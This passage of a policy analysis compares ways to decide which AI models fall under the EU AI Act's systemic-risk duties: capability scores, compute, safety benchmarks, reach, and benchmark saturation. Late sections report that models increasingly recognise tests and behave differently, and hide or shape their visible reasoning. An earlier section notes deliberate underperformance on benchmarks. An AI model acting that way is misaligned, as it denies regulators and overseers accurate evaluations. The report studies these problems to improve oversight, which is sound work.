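so it has high-impact capabilities. Another invented model, with results of 0.66, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.85, scores only 0.77 and falls outside the class. It would need about two more percentage points on every benchmark to get in.

Some of the real models in the trial, which reflects the state of the field in February 2025, came out as follows.

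| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.66 |

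Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold. Mistral Large would have reached it with half a percentage point more on each benchmark. The published multipliers are rounded and give GPT-4o a score of 0.98, just below its own threshold, so a regulator would have to publish them to more decimal places.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the stronger reasoning models of its day, but it came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, has a better maths result in the table than OpenAI's o1-preview. That must be a faulty run or one of the few missing entries the researchers filled in statistically. They call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures, and say a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

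They also offer a simpler version, roughly a plain average of the results, which seems preferable for a law. A plain average of the four results puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o, and a company's lawyer could check it without learning any statistics.

Either version has a ceiling. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score

$$2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 - 5.25 = 4.90$$

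and o3-mini had already reached 3.11. If one model got 98 per cent on everything and another got 99, their scores would differ by only 0.10, even if one of them could do far more outside the tests. The score stops measuring progress as its benchmarks fill up, so it only works if somebody keeps replacing them.

Even with fresh benchmarks, the score is a weak indicator of danger. It captures about 69 per cent of the variation between the models' results, and the PCA includes no measure of whether a skill could hurt anyone.

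### Screening and measurement

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest three steps, with cut-offs that they describe as illustrative.

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 per cent is out.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model that scores below 40 and 45 per cent respectively is out.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and calculate the score.

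In the trial, the first step would have eliminated 19 of the 33 models, and none of the nine that reached the threshold would have been eliminated at any step. Unfortunately, the first step would also have eliminated DeepSeek-R1, which scored 49.9 per cent, so nobody would have run the later tests, where the fault was even more obvious. The second step should also state more clearly whether a model must fail both tests to be eliminated, since Llama 3.1 405B fell short in science but just passed in maths.

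The measurement protocol fixes details that caused trouble when three governments tested the same model in 2024. The model gets no worked examples and reasons step by step, at a fixed level of randomness. Testers run MMLU-Pro once, and run every other question set three times and average the results. In the agent tests, the model has a command line, Python and a tool for editing files.

This protocol does not try to bring out the most a model can do. The researchers argue that it doesn't have to, since they only need to compare models with one another. That is reasonable if the same settings suit every model about equally well, but DeepSeek-R1's result shows that they may not. The protocol also does not state how many tokens a model may use, a setting that helped cause the governments' results to differ.

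Companies would also have an incentive to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban them from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch offenders. If the regulator got a much better score using the methods a company said it had used, the regulator's score would count. The researchers also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. This deterrent may be weak, since a company could report a poor score under the official settings and advertise a better one under its own settings.

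### How stable is the ranking?

In an annex, the researchers changed their data in several ways and checked how much the ranking changed. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when they are identical. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs changed order.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of about 2.5 percentage points in every result | 0.97 |
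| Random errors of about 5 points | 0.91 |
| Leaving out one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Leaving out two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Leaving out 20 of the 33 models, chosen at random | 0.98 on average |
| Leaving out 30 models | 0.81 on average |

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, but call the analysis preliminary. The overall ranking looks stable. The regulator's choice of models for working out the weights hardly matters, and no single benchmark dominates.

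Whether a law applies to a model, however, depends on which side of the threshold its score falls, not on its rank. Random errors of 2.5 points per benchmark typically shift the score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. A regulator could deal with this by retesting every model near the threshold. Random errors also differ from the problem with DeepSeek-R1, where one fault lowered all four results at once.

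### What changes every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that twice a year the regulator, perhaps with an expert group, review the benchmarks, the threshold, the list of models above it and the instructions for running the tests. The regulator would remove saturated benchmarks and could add new ones that met the criteria. The instructions for testing agents would probably change most, because agent testing is newer. The researchers also want any policy that uses their method to allow it to be replaced with a better one.

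A new benchmark changes the weights and the scale, so a score of 0.99 in January would not mean the same as 0.99 in July. The regulator would therefore have to run the reference model on the new tests too.

Six-month revisions are hard to fit into EU law. The final stages of a delegated act under Article 51(3) usually take three to six months. If every revision needed one, each new set of numbers could be nearly out of date when it took effect. The Commission could set the method in a delegated act and put the numbers in guidelines, but guidelines may be too weak a basis for numbers that determine who has legal duties.

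Companies would have trouble with the timetable as well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the six studies, reports that a large training run typically takes two to six months, so a company could start training under one threshold and finish under the next. The paper suggests that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds. This would help with compute, where the trend is fairly steady, but a score on benchmarks that the regulator has not chosen yet is much harder to forecast.

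### A threshold that rises with the frontier

The trial used GPT-4o as the reference model. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic references. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79. If that became the threshold, only o1-preview and o3-mini would still qualify. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, would no longer qualify, although none had become less capable.

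The researchers intend the method to work this way because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models. They expect the threshold would hardly ever fall.

If a model left the class, its provider would no longer have duties under Article 55, which include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. For now, the compute presumption would still apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so such a model could leave the class because of its score only if the Commission let the score override the compute presumption.

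There are good arguments for letting older models drop out of regulation. Erben and colleagues point out that a model that was once risky may no longer be, because people build defences, sometimes with newer AI. Regulators also have limited staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues' projections for the number of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, and even a number near the low end would be a lot of work for a unit that size.

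But a rising threshold is based on the assumption that society has adapted, and that assumption should be checked. If vaccines and DNA screening have made a model's knowledge of viruses harmless, someone should be able to show it. The number of better models on the market is no evidence either way. The problem is worse for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

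Erben and colleagues would have the Commission catch dangerous models below the threshold by designating them individually. But Article 51 allows a designation only if a model's capabilities or impact are *equivalent* to high-impact capabilities. An older model that has fallen behind the most advanced ones would no longer qualify on capabilities, so the Commission would have to designate it based on its impact.

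An absolute threshold avoids this problem because it marks a fixed level of harm. For example, Anthropic's CB-1 definition, which covers help with known weapons, applies whatever other models can do. Saturation is also less of a problem for absolute thresholds. A test that ranks the best models has to distinguish a score of 97 per cent from one of 98, but a test of whether a model exceeds a fixed level of danger only has to be accurate near that level, and it remains useful even if every new model passes.

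Absolute thresholds are much harder to set. Somebody has to establish what test result corresponds to real help with a weapon, and general benchmarks in maths and programming do not show that. The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps growing as training methods improve, and eventually includes models from small companies and university groups. These models may need the same scrutiny, but their developers have much less money to pay for it.

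The EU could use a relative threshold to decide when duties begin and an absolute one to decide when they end. A model would enter the class by reaching the frontier and leave it only when its provider, or the AI Office, had shown that it no longer posed a serious risk. The class would grow, but an old model that nobody is changing needs few new tests. Its provider would mainly have to keep it secure and report incidents.

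### Compute, safety tests and reach

The companion studies propose other ways to select models.

| Indicator | What it measures | When the figure is available | Suggested trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Capability score | General ability on benchmarks | After training | The score of a reference model |
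| Safety benchmarks | Harmful abilities and tendencies | After training | For an expert group to decide |
| Reach | People who use the model directly | After release, every month | Probably millions of users |

Compute is the only one of these that can warn a regulator in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate it by a simple rule,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, only about 6 per cent more.

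Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Since the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would have to double roughly every six months to keep covering that number. More efficient training through better algorithms is a reason to lower it, and they cite DeepSeek-V3 as a recent example, but they would rather not lower it because that would bring in many older models.

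Llama 3.1 405B is above the present compute threshold but would be below the proposed one. Its capability score was also well below GPT-4o's, so the two indicators agree. When they disagree, the capability score is the more direct evidence, if the test worked. Erben and colleagues are wary of benchmarks, partly because companies can deliberately underperform on them, but are open to using them alongside compute.

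Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model well behind the frontier could still help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual trigger" based on both general capabilities and results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms. The benchmarks would be reviewed every six months.

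The argument is convincing, but the two-stage procedure partly undermines it. All models would first take inexpensive tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored poorly on capability and raised no concern on the other two would normally skip the detailed safety tests, unless someone planned to use it in a sensitive field such as medicine. A mediocre general model that was very good at virology could therefore avoid being tested on it. Adding a short biology and cybersecurity test to the first stage would fix much of this problem.

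Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage, and many existing safety tests cover only narrow problems. On AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard, many models gave unacceptable answers more than 10 per cent of the time. A regulator would still have to decide what failure rate should trigger legal duties.

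A model's reach matters for a different kind of harm. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worry about models that slant political information or repeat stereotypes. Millions of slanted answers could shift public opinion, even if each does little damage and the model isn't advanced. They think such harm is almost certainly happening already, though they don't expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe.

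Under the proposal, providers would count the people who send a model more than a minimum number of requests each month. Public figures such as downloads or web searches would not be suitable, because they show popularity rather than use. When a company builds an app on someone else's model, the model's provider may see only one customer even if the app has a million users, so the app company would also report its users.

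Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users to cover hundreds of companies. They suggest collecting figures for several months before setting the threshold, because nobody knows how many people in the EU use each model. This is sensible for any new threshold. But adding reach as a criterion would extend the regulator's job beyond weapons and hacking to political and social bias, and the same small staff would need expertise in both areas.

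### A model that designs proteins

ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is valuable for vaccines and medicines, but in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that it could also make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They did no experiments, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the larger ones are available only through the company's servers, with safety filters.

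Compute would not catch it. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a tenth of the EU threshold, and attribute it to the smallest version. That can hardly be right. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives

$$6 \times (1.4 \times 10^{9}) \times (7.71 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{21}$$

which is over 160 times less. The published figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. The difference matters for a rule like President Biden's limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for biological models. The largest ESM3 would have exceeded it about tenfold, but the version that anyone can download would have been far below it.

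The capability score would do even worse. ESM3 cannot answer questions in English or write programs, so it would get zero on everything and score −5.25, lower than any of the 33 models in the trial. Reach would not help either, since a specialised tool has few users and Röttger and colleagues do not count people who run a model privately for themselves. A safety benchmark could catch it, but only if specialists wrote one that tested protein design instead of listing questions for a chatbot.

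These indicators would apply to ESM3 only if it also counted as a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a model normally uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and generates language, and models of physical systems are an example of what doesn't qualify. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing for generality in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A protein model would probably fail that test too, even if it could do many different tasks within biology.

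The Act does seem to allow for such models. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "biological sequences" as a type of input or output to consider, and refers to separate thresholds for each type. The Commission could therefore set a much lower compute threshold for biological models. It would also need to test what they can design, because a threshold low enough to cover the small ESM3 would probably cover many harmless research tools as well.

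None of this would apply until the Commission accepted that a model can be general-purpose within a single field. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 on a broader reading of the Act and to revise its guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it was not general-purpose. An amendment would be more reliable, but the Commission can change its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council.

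## How quickly tests lost their value, and how they were replaced, 2025 to 2026

Even the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed would have come too late for some tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

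If the Commission had adopted a delegated act in March making ARC-AGI-3 compulsory, scores could have risen from almost zero to almost perfect before the act took effect.

Other tests lasted longer. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, consists of visual puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3 per cent for OpenAI's o3. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by experts in many subjects. The best score in the paper that introduced it (Phan and colleagues, 2025) was 8 per cent. Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, though that model had access to tools.

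| Test | What it covers | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 22 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% or 100%, depending on the setup (November 2026) | 8 |
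| ExploitBench | Cybersecurity | 78.5% (July 2026) | 100% (September 2026) | 2 |

ExploitBench matters most for risk evaluation because it is the only one of the four that tests a dangerous skill. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the test as saturated. The programmer Simon Willison's comparison of the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also lists a harder security test, ExploitGym, on which the score rose only from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent. A regulator could therefore have switched to ExploitGym in September, provided someone had already built it.

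Abilities also spread quickly to cheaper systems. An annual contest on ARC-AGI-2 requires entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 24.03 per cent in 2025 and 91.25 per cent in 2026, when four teams passed 85 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entrant's system, which used an open model and four graphics processors for twelve hours and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50 per cent in 2025 to identify the world's most advanced models, systems built for this contest would now also exceed it.

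### One model, 70 per cent or 100

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it selects. The harness adapted for OpenAI's models also keeps their private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had found in July that the official harness was lowering its model's scores. Its engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8 per cent on simple games. They found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and that it dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*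 (2026) reports that correcting both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. The company estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

ARC Prize chose a plain setup to compare models fairly and make their weaknesses easy to see. OpenAI prefers the settings used in its own products, which an attacker would normally use too.

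However, the adapted setup makes companies harder to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), compared with 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra scored 100 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but this does not show that it is more capable than Fable. A regulator could ask for both scores and use the standard harness for rankings and the best available setup for safety decisions.

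Even with a fixed harness, the result depends on how long the model is allowed to think. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the highest effort setting and 38.6 per cent at medium. A regulator who chose the medium setting to save money would have underestimated the model and spent more, about $48,000 instead of $26,000, because the model needed more moves to finish the games.

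### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used language benchmarks and found that 29 of them were saturated. Hobbhahn and colleagues had looked only at how close the top models were to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$, and calculate whether the gap is large compared with the uncertainty in the scores:

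$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the gap}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

When the top five models are almost tied, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. The researchers regard an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

Suppose the best model gets 95 per cent of 400 questions right and the fifth-best gets 91. The ordinary standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so R is about 2.2 and S is only 0.007. By that measure, the test still separates the models well. But the study replaces the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. This raises the standard error to about 8 points and S to 0.78, so the test counts as saturated.

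When the researchers used the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same saturation category. Most moved by just one category out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

S also cannot distinguish a test that every leading model has mastered from one on which they are all stuck at 20 per cent. The researchers call the second case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to tell apart from saturation. A regulator can easily tell them apart by looking at the scores, and should do so because they have opposite implications for safety.

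Age and size were the two best predictors of saturation, although the simple trend with age was weak enough that it could be due to chance. About 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. The high figure for new benchmarks suggests that replacement tests often saturate quickly too. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower S for the same gap in scores, though more questions also make small differences easier to detect.

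In the study, tests written by experts seemed to stay useful longer than crowdsourced tests of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, but the best models have since come close to the maximum score on its second version.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre described broader problems in *AI benchmarking* (2025), a review of about 110 studies. Many benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim, and some never define what they are meant to measure. Companies use high scores to impress customers, which discourages them from looking hard for flaws. New benchmarks also arrive slowly, which can delay warnings about risks. The Centre published the review in September, a month before its proposal for a capability score made of benchmarks. The review and the proposal are compatible if somebody maintains the benchmarks, but the review gives good reasons not to rely on such a score alone.

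### When scores rise for the wrong reason

Part of the rise in scores may come from contamination. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 confirmed the company had trained on data from two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. It also cites a study in which many leading models showed signs of having memorised test questions from those benchmarks.

Wrong answer keys cause the reverse problem by holding scores down. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had checks that rejected working solutions. It also found, as Akhtar and colleagues recount, that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software in training, so a model could score higher without becoming a better programmer.

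Forty of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had documented problems, including leaked questions, wrong answers and unbalanced data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the others, but the problems may not have caused the saturation, because the benchmarks were also older and people had had more time to find faults in them.

### What the best-known tests leave out

If a regulator replaces a saturated test with a harder one of the same kind, the new test will probably miss any danger the old one missed. Prandi and colleagues measured how well popular benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They took 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from the Code and checked which of them each benchmark question tested.

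The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Human experts and three AI models labelled the same sample of 597 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label all the questions, some of which received several labels.

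| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Seeking power or resisting control | 15 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
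| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The large numbers at the top overstate what the benchmarks measure. Most of the questions about false information come from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the researchers counted a wrong answer in such an exam as a hallucination. They therefore classified 88 per cent of all the questions as relevant to "harmful manipulation", though only 642 tested whether a model could manipulate or deceive anyone.

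The total is also too large. It includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the test itself has about 14,000. The count seems to include roughly 100,000 practice questions that come with the test. This affects the percentages but not the zeros.

The coverage of weapons may be even thinner than it looks. The study links 3,396 questions to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but 1,857 of these are labelled "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways". Of those, 1,852 come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the AI gave the label for false information to the same number of questions. It probably applied both labels to most of the exam more or less automatically, since difficult academic questions do not normally show whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully.

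Humanity's Last Exam is a harder test that leaves the same gaps. The researchers included it to see whether a newer benchmark written by experts would cover the risks better, but it had only two questions about hacking and none about weapons.

Some companies do test for these dangers, despite the zeros. OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's biology questions, but Prandi and colleagues left out such specialised tests, along with coding benchmarks. The study shows only that a company cannot meet the EU's requirements with famous public benchmarks alone, and the researchers conclude no more than that.

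Tests designed for safety also have gaps. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 used prepared prompts to test only for known risks, and only two were designed to find entirely unexpected behaviour. Only 72 included a clear statement of the risks they left out.

Another problem is that 79 per cent of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass rates. A model that fails 2 per cent of a safety test by insulting people gets the same score under this scoring as one that fails 2 per cent by explaining how to spread a disease. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues also calculate that two models with similar failure rates can differ about tenfold in real risk, once we account for how often users make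 the requests that cause the failures.

### A realistic test of last year's models

A laboratory trial avoids many of these problems, but it takes much longer. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use only ordinary internet resources.

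Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of assisted to unassisted success, which Vaccaro and colleagues call U, was therefore 0.79. This figure is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The data are compatible with values from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI could have cut people's chances of completing the tasks by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

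The detailed results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, although this difference could also be due to chance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

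Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. The AI group's opinion of the models fell during the eight weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them, problems that a multiple-choice exam cannot reveal.

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but a regulator could not use it to clear GPT-6.2.

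Unlike most benchmarks, though, the trial is far from saturated. With success rates of 5 to 7 per cent, the same tasks could measure much more capable models for years. A regulator could repeat the trial with new volunteers and new models, using the same laboratory and instructions. That would save the time needed to design a study, but not the eight weeks or the cost of running it.

### When a model recognises the test

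New models can often recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed a scenario where a model had behaved badly. Newer Claude models behaved badly less often but stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or just better at recognising tests.

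Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out whether it has noticed a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore notice a test without mentioning it.

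This makes a test of behaviour less reliable even if every question is new and secret, because the model can recognise the kind of situation. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, but a more capable model may notice subtler clues. They can also compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but usually only after its release.

### Four ways to replace a test

The simplest fix is to keep the questions secret. This protects against contamination but not saturation, since a model that has really become good at virology will also do well on secret virology questions. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample included only four private ones, so the study could have missed a considerable benefit.

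Comparing public and hidden scores, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested, can reveal cheating only if the two sets are equally difficult. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard, which uses a separate set. Developers might have trained on the public games, or those games might have been easier. If test designers wrote all the questions first and then split them randomly between the two sets, a large gap would be much stronger evidence of contamination.

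Keeping test questions secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified. When testers send questions to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could keep copies. Entrants in the ARC contest avoid this by running their systems offline, but companies are reluctant to hand over their most valuable models.

Replacing test questions regularly deals with leaks, because old questions no longer help anyone cheat. Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests periodically and keeping a hidden subset of questions that changes over time. They also advise designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test. Deciding in advance is especially useful for a regulator, since a company whose model is about to fail will otherwise argue that the test has become unsuitable. The main drawback of replacement is that experts have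 to keep writing questions, and a new set may be easier or harder than the last.

A harder version of a test sometimes gives models only a little more room to improve. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68 per cent on it, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test could still rank the leading models in November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2.

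METR has built harder software tasks and measures them by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the length would grow by a factor of

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR would then need tasks at least that long. If three people each had to attempt 50 such tasks to establish how long they take, the work would come to 40,500 hours, more than 20 years for one full-time employee. A regulator could estimate the times instead, but then it would know much less precisely what a score meant.

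Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks requiring written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. A test has no fixed ceiling, however, if models can always do better at its task. In Artificial Analysis's AA-3D test, for example, models build interactive 3D scenes and people rate the results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1,318 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,271. Such ratings can rank models for a long time, but a regulator cannot use them to tell whether either model has reached a particular level of danger, and the human raters cost money.

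Unsolved problems in mathematics and science can also serve as tests, and GPT-6 Astra has already helped solve some. Their answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet. But each problem works only once, and a model's failure to solve one is weak evidence of its ability, because most experts would fail too.

### Putting old and new tests on one scale

All these repairs make it harder to compare a new score with an old one. If one model scored 88 per cent on last year's test and another scores 50 per cent on this year's, we can compare them only if we know how much harder the new test is.

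Item response theory, a set of methods that exam boards use for the same purpose, estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model gets half of such questions right.

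Let the old questions have a difficulty of 0. A model that answers 88 per cent of them correctly has an ability of

$$\theta = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

If the new questions have a difficulty of 2, the formula predicts that this model will score 50 per cent, 38 points lower than before, even though it has not lost any ability.

| Ability $\theta$ | Old test ($b = 0$) | New test ($b = 2$) |
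|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |

The new test also separates strong models much better. As ability rises from 3 to 4, the score rises by 15 points on the new test and by 3 on the old one.

Testers find the difficulty of the new questions by giving the old and new tests to some of the same models. If several models with an ability of 2 get half of the new questions right, those questions have a difficulty of about 2. A regulator could then set its threshold at an ability of, say, 2.5 and keep it there as the tests change.

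The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, but these overlapped enough to connect the rest. The formula adds a slope for each benchmark because scores rise more sharply with ability on some tests than on others.

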